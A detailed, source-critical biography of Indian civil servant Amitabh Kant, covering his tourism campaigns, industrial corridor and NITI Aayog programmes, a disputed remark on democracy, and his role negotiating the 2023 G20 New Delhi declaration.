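# Amitabh Kant: Indian civil servant, NITI Aayog chief executive and G20 sherpa

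## How did a district officer in Kerala come to run India's tourism campaigns?

Amitabh Kant, born in Varanasi in 1956, is a retired Indian civil servant who worked in government from 1980 to 2025. He first became known for two tourism campaigns, "God's Own Country" for the southern state of Kerala and "Incredible India" for the whole country. He later worked on the manufacturing drive Make in India, ran the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, and negotiated for India in the G20, a forum of large economies, until he resigned in June 2025.

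Kant's official NITI Aayog CV gives no dates for his Kerala jobs but appears to list the most recent first. Business Today's *A man for all seasons* gives most of the later dates.

| Years | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 2001 | Sub-collector, Thalassery | Kerala |
| | Managing director, Matsyafed (fisheries federation) | Kerala |
| | Collector, Kozhikode district | Kerala |
| | Managing director, Kerala State Industrial Development Corporation | Kerala |
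| | Secretary for tourism | Kerala |
| 2001 to 2007 | Joint secretary, Ministry of Tourism | Central government |
| Undated | Chairman and managing director, India Tourism Development Corporation | Central government |
| Until 2009 | Principal secretary, industries | Kerala |
| 2009 to 2014 | Head of the Delhi Mumbai Industrial Corridor Development Corporation (DMICDC) | Central government |
| 2014 to 2016 | Secretary, Department of Industrial Policy and Promotion | Central government |
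| 2016 to 2022 | Chief executive, NITI Aayog | Central government |
| 2022 to 2025 | G20 sherpa, the prime minister's negotiator | Central government |

### The service and its ladder

The Indian Administrative Service (IAS) is the career service that fills the top posts in India's districts, states and central ministries. Recruits enter through a national examination, and the central government assigns each of them to a state, known as the officer's cadre, for their whole career. Kant was assigned to Kerala. A young officer starts as a sub-collector, in charge of part of a district, and then becomes a collector, who runs the whole district for the state. Later postings are in state-owned companies and in state departments, which are headed by secretaries.

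The central government borrows officers from the states for some years at a time. Its ranks rise from joint secretary, who leads one wing of a ministry, to additional secretary and then secretary, the top civil servant in a department under its minister. Moving from secretary in a state to joint secretary in Delhi is therefore not a demotion, even though the new title sounds lower.

Other Kerala officers made the same move. Suman Billa, who joined the service in 1996, went from sub-collector in a hill district to Kerala's tourism secretary and then to joint secretary in the Ministry of Tourism, according to Travel Trends Today's *Suman Billa Appointed Joint Secretary, Ministry of Tourism*. Kant's transfer to Delhi was ordinary, but what he did in the two tourism jobs takes more explaining.

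### Boats, roads and an airport

At Thalassery, a town on Kerala's coast, Kant widened roads, cleared stalls and buildings that had spread onto public land, and moved the fish market from the centre to the beach. At Matsyafed he introduced fibreglass boats and outboard motors, and started auctioning the catch on the beach as it came ashore. The auctions "substantially enhanced returns to traditional fishermen", according to a CV that NITI Aayog published while Kant was its chief executive. The CV gives no figure for the increase.

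As collector of Kozhikode, formerly Calicut, he renovated Mananchira, the green at the city's centre, and worked on the airport's expansion, which he set up as a private-sector project with a user fee. He also cleared about 450 encroachments and widened 26 roads, by his own count in Business Today's *'Was given tourism as punishment posting'* (2025). Kant says a communist state government later punished him for this by leaving him without a post for about ten months and then sending him to tourism, a department nobody wanted. In Indian Masterminds' *Meet Amitabh Kant, the Mastermind of Incredible India Campaign*, he put the gap at seven months. The story may well be true, but it comes from Kant alone, and his CV lists the industrial corporation between Kozhikode and the tourism job.

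### God's Own Country

Kant did not write Kerala's slogan, "God's Own Country". India Today dates the campaign to 1989 and traces the slogan to the late Walter Mendis, who worked on it with the advertising agency Mudra. It credits T. K. Harshan of the agency Stark Communications with making the slogan a brand. New Zealand had used the phrase before. Mudra worried that the tourism minister, a communist, would object to the word "God", but he backed the slogan.

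India Today also calls Kant the campaign's "key architect" and says he was tourism secretary at the time. If that means 1989, it is hard to reconcile with the usual order of civil service postings. Kant then had nine years' service, and officers at that stage usually run districts. One service record published by IIT Kanpur shows an officer still working as a collector in 1996, after at least seven years' service. Kant probably inherited the slogan and developed the tourism it advertised. Republic World's *Meet Amitabh Kant, the IAS Officer Behind G20, Make in India* goes too far in saying that he "conceptualised" the campaign.

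The policy behind the slogan began with what Kerala offered tourists. Outsiders knew the state for one beach, Kovalam, and Kant thought it drew many visitors who spent little. His department promoted things that other beach destinations could not copy: the backwaters (a network of lagoons and canals), Ayurvedic medicine, Kathakali dance-drama, the martial art Kalaripayattu and traditional architecture. Kant says the state brought carpenters home from the Gulf to revive houseboats.

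Private firms shared the marketing with the state. In 2002, after Kant had left for Delhi, the state announced its Tourism Vision 2025, which set out this division of labour. *Kerala's Responsible Tourism Approach* describes the plan as one in which private businesses run tourism and the state facilitates. An earlier policy had already ruled out relaxing building and environmental rules for tourism.

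Kant worked with others on this too. According to an Indian Masterminds profile, A. Jayathilak worked closely with Kant and another officer, V. Venu, while heading the state's tourism corporation. By his own account, Kant told Business Today, Kerala went from "a $20 to a $500 destination", but he did not say whether he meant per night, per day or per trip.

### Incredible India

Kant joined the Ministry of Tourism in July 2001. The September 11 attacks came two months later, followed by the war in Afghanistan and, in December, an armed attack on India's Parliament. Foreign governments advised against travel. Kant recalled hotel occupancy of 15 to 20 per cent in an interview about his book (afaqs!, *The way India was branded*) and 20 to 25 per cent in another interview (gfiles, *The quality of experience for the tourist comes from the quality of infrastructure*).

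The Ministry of Tourism's *India Tourism Statistics 2010* shows a milder fall in foreign arrivals, of a tenth, from 2.65 million in 2000 to 2.38 million in 2002. But its breakdown by mode of travel implies that arrivals by air fell by about a quarter, from 2.61 million to 1.95 million, while overland arrivals rose about tenfold. A rise that abrupt may partly reflect a change in counting. Even so, visits by the long-haul travellers the ministry wanted fell much more than the total suggests.

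Until then, the ministry's 18 foreign offices had each run their own advertising, and one of them promoted "Spiritual India". Kant's main decision was to replace these separate campaigns with a single centrally run brand. He wanted to move away from images of holy men and snake charmers and to attract what he called discerning travellers, since mass tourism would strain roads and hotels that were already inadequate. Market research suggested that India's advantage was its culture and heritage, so the campaign promoted those and left out cricket and Bollywood.

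The agency Ogilvy & Mather supplied the creative work. Storyboard18 credits it with the idea of "Incredible India" and traces the logo, in which an exclamation mark replaces the first letter of "India", to a doodle by its creative director, V. Sunil. Kant also credits Sunil with the mark. Piyush Pandey of Ogilvy, an old college friend of Kant's, told Business Today that Kant's part was to win over the government and the tourism minister, Jagmohan, although the design looked nothing like the wordy advertisements that ministries usually ran. Despite the friendship, Pandey had no obvious reason to give away his own agency's credit. After three years the international account passed to Grey Worldwide, under Pratap Suthan. Inside the ministry, Venu, the colleague from Kerala, "played a major role", according to Kerala Tourism (2016). As the client, Kant set the brief, insisted on one brand and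 got an unusual design approved. In a government ministry, getting approval is perhaps harder than producing the design.

He also worked on what visitors found when they arrived. At the Ajanta and Ellora caves, he told gfiles, the authorities moved 462 encroachments three kilometres away and introduced cleaner buses, an approach similar to the one he had taken in Kozhikode.

A second campaign, "Atithi Devo Bhava" ("the guest is God"), screened, trained and certified taxi drivers, guides, immigration officers and tourist police, who are the first people tourists meet. The ministry launched it in January 2005 in Delhi, Mumbai, Goa, Hyderabad, Jaipur, Agra and Aurangabad. The first phase trained about 26,000 people, and the second, which began that November, aimed to train 75,000 more by the end of 2006, according to domain-b's *Tourist arrivals boost forex earnings to Rs23,000 crore* (2006).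 Kant came to think the campaign was more important than Incredible India.

There is little evidence on whether behaviour changed. The Indian Institute of Tourism and Travel Management's *Evaluation of social awareness campaign for good behaviour towards tourists* (2011) surveyed 14,697 people in 49 cities. Four in five remembered the advertisements, but 71 per cent thought India did not treat tourists properly, and a quarter had personally come across cheating or harassment. The survey mostly concerned television spots with the actor Aamir Khan, which began in 2009, after Kant had left. It did not test how the trained drivers and officials behaved.

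### How much did the campaign achieve?

The ministry's figures for the years around the campaign are these.

| Year | Foreign arrivals in India (million) | Tourism receipts (US$ billion) | World arrivals (million) | India's share of world arrivals | India's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.65 | 3.46 | 683 | 0.39% | 50 |
| 2002 | 2.38 | 3.10 | 703 | 0.34% | 54 |
| 2004 | 3.46 | 6.17 | 762 | 0.45% | 44 |
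| 2007 | 5.08 | 10.73 | 894 | 0.57% | 41 |
| 2010 | 5.78 | 14.19 | 940 | 0.61% | 40 |

Kant overstated how much tourism grew during the campaign. He told afaqs! that arrivals rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million and earnings from $2.2 billion to $11.8 billion. The $11.8 billion matches the official figure for 2008, but official receipts had not been as low as $2.2 billion since the early 1990s, and arrivals did not pass 5.6 million until 2010.

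The official rise is still large, and growth in world travel accounts for only part of it. India received 5.1 million visitors in 2007, 2.7 million more than in 2002. If it had only regained its 2000 share of world arrivals, it would have received about 3.5 million. Recovery and world growth would therefore account for about 1.1 million of the increase, and the other 1.6 million need an explanation particular to India. This division is rough and may be unfair to the campaign, since advertising could have hastened the recovery too. The timing helps Kant's case, because India's arrivals rose by 14.3 per cent in 2003 while world arrivals fell by 1.7 per cent.

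Other things besides advertising were also particular to India in those years. Kant insisted that branding would fail without better airports and more flights, and by 2009 he thought that air links with Europe and America had improved a lot. From 1980 to 2023, foreign arrivals moved over the long run with air transport, national income and the exchange rate. Many of the visitors counted were also people whom a holiday advertisement would not have attracted. In 2010, 60 per cent of Chinese visitors and 57 per cent of Japanese visitors came on business, and 432,000 people came from Bangladesh, most of them overland.

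Receipts per visitor rose from about $1,300 in 2002 to $2,100 in 2007, which is consistent with a move upmarket. Part of the increase came from the stronger rupee. In rupees, receipts per visitor rose 38 per cent before adjusting for inflation.

Spending on overseas promotion later fell from 2.49 billion rupees in 2010–11 to 1.83 billion in 2012–13, according to a government answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. Arrivals still rose, from 5.8 million in 2010 to 6.6 million in 2012. They passed 10 million in 2017, according to the Ministry of Tourism's *India Tourism Statistics at a Glance* (2020). That had been the target for 2010, according to Travel Trends Today. Advertising can keep attracting visitors for some years, so these figures do not show that the money was wasted, but they are rough evidence against claims of a fixed return on each dollar.

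In Business Today's *India is missing out on billions in tourism revenue* (2026), Kant argues that $200 million of overseas marketing would bring a million more tourists and $3.6 billion, an 18-fold return, and that the original campaign delivered the same return. His own figure of $3,000 per foreign visitor would give a 15-fold return. More seriously, he assumes that the advertising would cause the million extra visits, which is the point in dispute. His claims about cuts to promotion are better supported. The Press Information Bureau (2026) reports only 32 crore rupees of promotional spending in 2024–25, and arrivals in 2024 were still about a tenth below their pre-pandemic peak.

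The government has not measured the effect much better. When two members of Parliament asked whether it had assessed the campaign's impact, the minister replied with the arrivals figures (*Incredible India Campaign*, Lok Sabha answer, 2011). The ministry later surveyed travellers in the United States, France and Australia about its 2011–12 advertisements. Some said they had changed their bookings in favour of India, according to Business Standard's *Study to assess impact of international media campaign*. That is better evidence, but the advertisements ran more than four years after Kant left the ministry.

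Most academic work on the campaign has examined questions other than whether it succeeded. In one such study, *Nation Branding* (2012), Kerrigan, Shivanandan and Hede showed nine of the campaign's images to a small group of Indian and foreign graduates. Six of the seven Indians remarked on the stereotyped picture of Indian women in colourful dress, and others found an image of a lone woman on an empty beach unreal. The group was too small to show how the general public saw the campaign, but the interviews suggest that some educated viewers did not see Kant's "young, vibrant and contemporary" India in the pictures.

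### *Branding India*

Kant gives his own account in *Branding India: An Incredible Story* (2009). He presents the slump of 2001 as an opportunity for a new kind of campaign, and Kerala and India as models for states that want jobs from tourism. The book is more careful than his interviews about baseline figures. Those that Kerrigan and colleagues take from it start from 2.65 million arrivals and $3.46 billion in 2000, the same as the ministry's. Other claims rest on his word, including that an initial budget of £50,000 earned about £5 million worth of publicity.

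Kant's main argument is that advertising is the easy part of building a tourism brand. The brand succeeds only if airports, roads, heritage sites and city services match the advertisements, and most of those belong to other ministries, states or municipalities. He told gfiles that Uttar Pradesh, the state with the Taj Mahal and Varanasi, had gone through 16 tourism secretaries in his five and a half years at the ministry. By the time the interview appeared in October 2009, he was running DMICDC, the company set up to plan new industrial cities between Delhi and Mumbai.

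## What did his industrial and development programmes achieve?

### New cities along a railway

India and Japan agreed on the Delhi Mumbai Industrial Corridor in 2006. India was planning a freight-only railway between Delhi and the ports near Mumbai, and the two governments wanted factories and new cities along it. Manufacturers would get reliable power and water and a fast route to the sea, which India's crowded older cities could not offer. Japan's state bank, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, took 26 per cent of the corridor's development corporation (DMICDC). In 2011 Japan promised $4.5 billion for projects with Japanese participation.

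The first phase covered seven industrial regions in six states. Each state supplied land, and the central government paid for main roads, drains, water and power. A company owned by both then allotted plots to firms. Kant's part as head of DMICDC was to commission the master plans, bring the states into these joint companies and get the money from the cabinet. The cabinet set aside 17,500 crore rupees (175 billion) in 2011.

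Acquiring land was difficult everywhere. At Dholera, a flat coastal area of 920 square kilometres about 100 km from Ahmedabad, Gujarat used a town planning scheme instead of buying out all the farmers. Under the scheme, the state takes up to half of each holding and gives back the rest as a smaller plot with a road and services. The owner gains from rising land values if the city is built, but may lose a working farm long before then. Farmers' groups protested and challenged the scheme in the Gujarat High Court.

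Little had been built when Kant left in 2014. At Shendra-Bidkin in Maharashtra, the environment ministry cleared the Shendra site only in June 2015 and the Bidkin site in February 2017, according to the *Proforma for Reporting to the Delivery Monitoring Unit* (2026) from the National Industrial Corridor Development Corporation (NICDC), as DMICDC is now called. The same document gives the best recent figures for any of the new cities. By 31 May 2026, firms and other users had received 332 plots at Shendra-Bidkin, covering 3,434 acres, nearly all of it for industry.

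Dholera is larger and emptier. Its first phase, which covers 22.54 square kilometres or about 2.5 per cent of the region, was 95 per cent complete in December 2023, according to The Week (2023). The expressway from Ahmedabad opened on 30 March 2026, and NICDC (2026) expected the airport to be ready by December. According to Life Science World, 434 companies have 4,641 acres in the four places with finished basic infrastructure: Dholera, Shendra-Bidkin and two much smaller townships. If that count is from about the same time as the Shendra-Bidkin figure, companies in the other three places have only about 1,200 acres between them.

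The main project Dholera has attracted is a chip factory. Tata plans to invest 91,526 crore rupees there with the Taiwanese firm PSMC, process 50,000 silicon wafers a month and create about 20,000 jobs, according to the India Semiconductor Mission, the government's chip programme. In April 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and Industry (2026) issued a notice on Tata's special economic zone at the site. Reports that builders had finished half the plant and that pilot production would start in late 2026 lacked full official confirmation that month, according to *Government advances Dholera semiconductor hub, but timelines and scale claims need caution* (Cygnus, 2026).

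The chip subsidies that India introduced in 2021 probably did more to bring about the factory than the corridor plan did. But the factory needed a big site with power and water, and Dholera had one. Kant's contribution here was to help prepare such sites, which filled slowly and mostly after he had left.

### Make in India and Startup India

In 2014 Kant became secretary of the Department of Industrial Policy and Promotion (DIPP), which also oversaw DMICDC. The new prime minister, Narendra Modi, launched Make in India that September. The aim was to raise manufacturing to 25 per cent of GDP by 2022, a date the government later moved to 2025, and to create 100 million jobs. Kant's department ran the campaign, opened more industries to foreign ownership and pressed other ministries to simplify their rules. V. Sunil, who had worked with Kant on Incredible India, again led the design work, which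 produced the campaign's symbol, a lion made of cogs.

Foreign direct investment rose from $36 billion in 2013–14 to $56 billion in 2015–16, though much of it went into services. Manufacturing's share of GDP fell from about 15 per cent in 2014 to about 13 per cent in 2023, according to World Bank figures. Factory output grew, but the rest of the economy grew faster. Make in India therefore failed to meet its main target. It is harder to say how much of this failure was Kant's, because he held the post for only two years and land, labour law, electricity prices and tariffs were mostly controlled by others.

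Startup India followed in January 2016, a month before he moved to NITI Aayog. It supports firms mainly by giving them official recognition. Under rules set in 2019, a firm could apply if it was less than ten years old, had annual turnover below 100 crore rupees and was working on something new or capable of growing fast. A recognised firm can certify its own compliance with some labour and environmental laws, pays lower patent fees and can bid more easily for government contracts. It can also apply for a three-year income tax holiday, but a separate board rejects many of these applications.

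The department had recognised more than 150,000 firms by the end of 2024. This is a count of successful applications, so it does not show how many of the firms are still trading or would have started anyway.

### Climbing the World Bank's table

DIPP's third campaign was to raise India's place in *Doing Business*, the World Bank's yearly ranking of how easily firms could operate in each country. Modi wanted India in the top 50. Kant's department went through the index item by item, and in 2015 it gave the states a list of 98 reforms and ranked each state by how many it had carried out. NITI Aayog credits Kant with driving this work and notes that some states later ranked their own districts.

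| *Doing Business* published | India's rank | Kant's post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 142 | DIPP |
| October 2015 | 130 | DIPP |
| October 2016 | 130 | NITI Aayog |
| October 2017 | 100 | NITI Aayog |
| October 2018 | 77 | NITI Aayog |
| October 2019 | 63 | NITI Aayog |

Most of the climb came after he left the department, but reforms take time to affect an index, so some of the later gains may be due to his work.

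A country could rise in this table without any benefit to most of its businesses. The World Bank asked lawyers, accountants and other specialists how long a hypothetical standard firm would need to register, get a building permit or connect to the grid, and for India it asked only about Delhi and Mumbai. A government could therefore concentrate on the listed procedures in two cities. India rose from 181st to 52nd on construction permits in a single year, but small workshops that never applied for a permit gained nothing from this, nor did firms in other cities, such as Patna.

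The World Bank also kept changing its method. In 2018 Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a research group in Washington, recalculated the scores with a constant method and concluded that the changes in method, not reform, explained India's rise to 100th place. Their work does not cover the two later jumps. By then India had a new bankruptcy law, which was a real reform.

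In September 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, the index behind Kant's best-known number from these years. The bank's reviewers had found improper changes to the data for China in one edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in another, and outside lawyers reported that senior managers had pressured staff over China's score. India was not among the countries with altered data.

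### A think tank without a budget

Kant became chief executive of NITI Aayog in February 2016. Modi had created it a year earlier in place of the Planning Commission, which wrote India's five-year plans and shared out a large part of the central government's grants to the states. NITI Aayog can write strategies (including one for AI in 2018), bring ministries and states together, and track and publish results, but it cannot order a ministry to act or pay a state to follow its advice.

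The prime minister chairs NITI Aayog, and a vice-chairman ranks between him and the chief executive. Its influence therefore depends heavily on whether officials believe the prime minister is watching. Rankings suited such a body because they cost little and no chief minister or district collector likes to come last.

### Ranking 112 districts

The Aspirational Districts Programme, which Modi launched in January 2018 to help India's poorest districts catch up with the others, took this method furthest. Officials picked 117 districts using an index of landlessness, health, schooling and basic services, and took at least one from nearly every state. West Bengal refused to let its five districts take part, which left 112.

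NITI Aayog set 49 indicators for each district, made up of 81 figures. Health and education each carry 30 per cent of the score, farming and water together carry 20 per cent, and the last 20 per cent is split between basic infrastructure and finance and job skills, which are counted together. Districts enter most of the figures themselves, and outside organisations check some of them with surveys. Every month a public website ranks the districts by how much they have improved, so a very poor district can come first. There was no large new fund, and district collectors were supposed to get more out of existing schemes, with a senior central official assigned to each district to clear obstacles in Delhi.

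Kant's formal role was to head the committee of central secretaries that supported the programme. NITI Aayog says he was "driving" the programme and that it "has succeeded in improving the socio-economic outcomes" of the districts. Several researchers have tested whether the programme improved those outcomes.

*Aspirational Districts Programme* (Guha Khasnobis, Uthup and colleagues, 2020), a review for the United Nations Development Programme released in June 2021, is the most favourable evaluation. It compared changes between March 2018 and March 2020 in the programme's districts with changes in a similar number of other poor districts, mostly in the same states. Early registration of pregnancies rose by 4.5 percentage points more in the programme's districts, and the share of home births with a trained attendant rose by 9.6 points more. New bank accounts under a national scheme rose by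 an extra 1,580 per 100,000 people. The sex ratio at birth and the linking of bank accounts to identity numbers did slightly worse than in the comparison districts.

They called the programme "immensely successful", but these figures don't support so strong a claim. The comparison covers only health and finance, and the results come without margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The health figures come from the government's own reporting system. Guha Khasnobis and colleagues argue that extra checks made the data more accurate in the programme's districts, so the true gains were larger. That is possible, but a monthly public ranking also gives officials a reason to report good news. UNDP was not independent of the programme either, since its experts worked in the programme's unit at NITI Aayog.

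Agarwal and Mishra's *Health Impact Evaluation of Aspirational Districts Program in India* avoided the reporting problem by using the National Family Health Survey, whose interviewers visit households and have no stake in any district's rank. The study matched 92 of the programme's districts with 389 others on the criteria officials had used for selection, and compared results from the 2015–16 and 2019–21 surveys. It found no statistically significant effect on any of 13 health measures after correcting for testing so many at once. Where the two studies measure roughly the same things, their results often point in opposite directions.

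| Extra change in the programme's districts | Guha Khasnobis and colleagues | Agarwal and Mishra |
|---|---|---|
| Babies breastfed within an hour of birth (percentage points) | +0.9 | −6.3 |
| Children with diarrhoea who received treatment (percentage points) | +4.8 | −5.3 |
| Girls born per 1,000 boys | −3.4 | +8.8 |

The definitions differ somewhat, most of all for diarrhoea, where the first study counts hospital inpatients and the second counts children given rehydration salts.

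The programme may still have improved health, because Agarwal and Mishra's estimates are imprecise. Their plausible range for its effect on the share of underweight children runs from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of three. They also had to leave out antenatal care, hospital births, stunting and wasting, because officials had used those measures to choose the districts. The UNDP review found one of its clearer gains in early antenatal care. Covid-19 also interrupted the second survey. In the districts surveyed before the pandemic, the share of underweight children fell by about four points more than in similar districts, but that result covers only 28 of the programme's districts and it, too, does not hold after the correction.

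The evidence on schools is better. In ThePrint's *India’s poorest districts need more than funds*, Das, Gupta and Singhal use household surveys of rural children from 2010 to 2024 to compare the programme's districts with their neighbours. More children aged eight and over could read a simple text or do basic arithmetic, with gains of up to 2 percentage points. Dropout fell, and teachers turned up more often. These effects are small, but the districts did not supply the data, and better teacher attendance is what one would expect if collectors had started to pay attention. An earlier study by Kapoor and Green, summarised in the Harvard Advanced Leadership Initiative's *India’s Aspirational Districts Programme Focuses Governance Efforts On Development*, found faster progress on four of five education indicators, but it compared the districts only with their own past.

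Publishing the ranking has done little to engage residents. In *Transparency without reach*, Prabhakar surveyed 2,107 people in Ranchi district. Fewer than 10 per cent had heard of the programme and only 4 per cent knew about the website. When she and Diwakar Kishore showed some of them a short video comparing Ranchi with its neighbours, attendance at a workshop on making complaints rose by 8 percentage points. So residents will use the information if someone brings it to them, but any effect the ranking has had has been mainly on officials.

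Ranchi's record also depends on the measure used. It was the most improved district on the UNDP review's overall index for 2018 to 2020. Prabhakar's later video showed that it had lost ground to its neighbours since 2018 on underweight children, pupil-teacher ratios and roads. These findings can both be true, because Ranchi could have improved while its neighbours improved faster.

NITI Aayog has since extended the method to blocks, the units below districts. On the evidence so far, the programme probably made schools in poor districts a little better and may have improved some health services. The claim that it transformed these districts has no good support.

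### Other work at NITI Aayog, and three books

NITI Aayog also drew up the government's 2021 plan for asset monetisation, under which private firms would pay to run roads, railways and power lines that the state still owned. The target was 6 trillion rupees over four years. Kant also led a national mission on electric vehicles and batteries. Electric models made up about 7 per cent of vehicle sales in 2024, well short of the 30 per cent the government wants by 2030. During the Covid-19 pandemic he chaired one of 11 emergency groups of officials. His group worked with companies and charities and handled aid from abroad.

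He published steadily in these years. He edited *The Path Ahead* (2018), a collection of essays by officials, economists and business leaders on the reforms that would let India grow faster. In *Incredible India 2.0* (2019) he argues that growth now depends on better government, especially in cities, infrastructure and the states. *Made in India*, a history of Indian business since independence, describes companies struggling under state licensing and doing better once the government relaxed its controls in 1991.

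### "Too much of a democracy"

After Kant spoke at an online event held by the magazine *Swarajya* in December 2020, the Press Trust of India, a news agency, reported him as saying that too much democracy was making reform difficult. Kant wrote on Twitter that this was "definitely not what I said", and the Hindustan Times withdrew its version of the story.

Alt News, a fact-checking site, found that Kant said "too much of a democracy" twice in the recording. About 26 minutes in, he said "we are too much of a democracy so we keep supporting everybody", complaining that earlier governments had spread industrial subsidies thinly to win votes instead of backing a few firms that could compete worldwide. Seven minutes later he said that tough reforms were very difficult in India and repeated the phrase, then praised the government for its courage on mining, coal, labour and agriculture. FactChecker's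 *Kant Denies Making Controversial Statement. But He Did. Twice* came to the same conclusion.

He then changed his defence. In an article for The Indian Express, which Scroll.in reported, he wrote that India was "too much of a democracy to mirror the China model". He argued that reform takes longer in a democracy because it needs the consent of everyone involved, and that saying so was factual, not anti-democratic. This is a reasonable point, but it is milder than what he said at the event. Neither of the passages that Alt News quotes mentions China, and he treated the need to please everyone as a fault that a bold government had overcome. The ruling party did not defend the wording. One of its ministers, Ravi Shankar Prasad, replied that "we are proud of our democracy", according to the Deccan Herald.

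His critics took the opposite view. *Too little democracy is why India’s reforms and progress are stymied*, an opinion article in ThePrint, argues that the worst economic decisions of those years came from too few checks. An independent central bank could have refused to cancel most of the country's banknotes overnight in 2016, and consultation with the states could have softened the sudden national lockdown of 2020. India's most important reforms, those of 1991, came from a government without a majority. The article also links India's slower growth to its fall in an international democracy index, but this is much weaker evidence because many other things changed in the same years.

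The farm laws were the test case when Kant spoke. Farmers were camped outside Delhi in protest, and in his article he defended the laws as the result of two decades of consultation. But democratic procedure had not slowed the laws down, since the government had first issued them as emergency decrees and then taken them through Parliament within days. In November 2021, after a year of protests, Modi announced that he would repeal them.

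## What did he do as India's G20 sherpa, and what has he done since?

Modi made Kant India's G20 sherpa in July 2022, days after he left NITI Aayog. A sherpa is a leader's personal negotiator in the year before a summit. Kant had spent his career on domestic policy rather than diplomacy. India was due to take over the G20's presidency that December, so he would chair the talks as well as speak for India.

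### How a G20 declaration is negotiated

The G20 presidency passes to a new country each year. Finance ministries and central banks handle one set of meetings, and the sherpas oversee the rest, including those on farming, health and energy. *The Indian G20 Presidency* (Shrivastava, Bharadwaj and Bhatt, 2023) reviewed 15 ministerial outcomes, 14 of which came from the sherpas' side. Officials draft texts in working groups, ministers normally approve them in a joint communiqué, and the sherpas turn the results into a declaration for the leaders to adopt.

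The G20 does not vote, so one member can block a sentence. Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets and work until no brackets are left. Phadnis (2025) gives examples in *G20 from the backroom*, a review of Kant's book about the presidency. Saudi Arabia would accept a climate "challenge" but not a climate "crisis". When France wanted a mention of the 2024 Olympics, Kant proposed mentioning two cricket world cups as well. In the final text, the members say they look forward to the Paris Games.

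### Why agreement was in doubt

Russia had invaded Ukraine less than five months before Kant took the post, and both Russia and the countries imposing sanctions on it were G20 members. At the Bali summit in November 2022, the members agreed at the last minute on two paragraphs about the war. Kant says in Outlook Business' *Amitabh Kant* (2023) that he "steered that declaration and got it through". Indonesia held the presidency then, and the only evidence for the claim is his own account.

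The Bali agreement lasted a couple of months. The Wire (2023) reported that Russia and China then objected to the two paragraphs, so none of India's ministerial meetings produced a joint communiqué. India instead published summaries in its own name, with the Russian and Chinese objections in footnotes. Kant therefore could not reuse the Bali wording, and Western governments had little reason to accept anything weaker.

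Work on the new text began in March or April 2023, a source in Kant's office told ThePrint. Two or three months before the summit, the sherpas of Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa met to seek an approach both sides might accept, and settled on not singling out any country. They then approached other members one by one or in small groups, according to a South African official quoted in ThePrint's *G20 Delhi Declaration* (2023). Indonesia had just held the presidency, and Brazil and South Africa were due to follow India, so all three had their own reasons to keep the G20 working.

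### The last two days

The sherpas held their last scheduled meeting at Manesar, outside Delhi, in the first week of September. On 8 September, the day before the summit, a 38-page draft had 75 agreed paragraphs, but the paragraph on the war in Ukraine was blank. Western members had approved a wording, which had gone to Russia for its views, and a European Union diplomat said Russia was blocking a compromise that everyone else could accept. Without agreement, India would have to issue a statement in its own name, and a G20 summit would end without a declaration for the first time. These details come from a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, *G20 draft declaration leaves paragraph on Ukraine blank* (2023). Kant told the press that day that the declaration was "almost ready".

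He describes what followed in an excerpt from his book, *G20 India leaders’ declaration nearly failed. A non-negotiable plan saved it*. He moved the talks to the G20 secretariat in Delhi and worked on a final draft with the sherpas Lyrio of Brazil, Dangor of South Africa and, later in the day, Djani of Indonesia. Around midnight he gave it to the other sherpas and told them it was not negotiable. He mentions more than 16 drafts but also calls this the first written one, perhaps because the earlier ones were passages of text that he had not put to the whole group.

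Germany's ambassador to India, Philipp Ackermann, confirmed the main point two days after the summit. He said India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia had handed out a paper copy on the Friday night with the message "take it or leave it", and had told anyone with a problem to speak to Modi. The United Service Institution of India's *Navigating Geopolitical Complexities* quotes his account.

Kant is the only source for other parts of the story. The G7, the group of rich Western countries and Japan, pressed India to invite Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, while the Russian negotiator Alexander Pankin wanted the text to mention sanctions, according to Republic World's *Amitabh Kant Reveals G7 Pressure on India to Invite Zelenskyy*. According to the book, India warned Russia that Zelenskyy would speak straight after Modi if Russia refused the draft, and Russia gave way. China then raised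 its own objections, though India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, publicly called China "very constructive".

An hour before the summit opened on 9 September, Modi asked Kant to reach a consensus soon, and Kant went back to the other sherpas to settle the remaining issues, according to Daily Excelsior's *An hour before G20 Summit, PM asked Kant to evolve ‘consensus’*. Modi announced the agreement that afternoon. Leaders usually adopt a declaration at the end of a summit, but Indian officials told The Wire that they wanted to avoid "buyer's remorse".

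### Kant's numbers and Kant's team

Kant's figures for the negotiation have changed over time. Just after the summit he wrote that the paragraphs on Ukraine had taken more than 200 hours of non-stop talks, 300 bilateral meetings and 15 drafts. Later in 2023 he told Outlook Business that 16 drafts had failed and the 17th had succeeded. By June 2024 he was giving the figure as 300 hours, according to The Indian Express (2024). Nobody else seems to have kept a count. Russia's sherpa, Svetlana Lukash, said agreement had taken almost 20 days, which fits a long negotiation but doesn't settle the number of hours.

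Career diplomats did much of the negotiating. ThePrint's *300 meetings & 200-plus hours of negotiations* names four: Abhay Thakur, Kant's deputy, who speaks Russian; Nagaraj Naidu Kakanur, who speaks Chinese and was the main negotiator on Ukraine; Eenam Gambhir, who speaks Spanish and had served in Latin America; and Ashish Kumar Sinha. Kant also set up an advisory group of retired diplomats. He named his officers publicly at the time, and Phadnis finds the book generous to them too. The opposition politician Shashi Tharoor, a former United Nations official, joked that the foreign service had lost "an ace diplomat" when Kant chose the IAS.

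### What the compromise gave up

The Bali and New Delhi texts differ most on who was responsible for the war.

| | Bali, November 2022 | New Delhi, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's responsibility | Quotes a UN resolution that deplores "the aggression by the Russian Federation against Ukraine" | Cites the same resolution by number, without quoting it |
| Russian troops | Quotes the resolution's demand for "complete and unconditional withdrawal" | No demand for withdrawal |
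| Condemnation | "Most members strongly condemned the war in Ukraine" | None; mentions the human suffering |
| Seizing territory | No equivalent sentence | All states must refrain from using force to take territory |
| Disagreement | Notes other views "of the situation and sanctions" | Notes "different views and assessments of the situation" |

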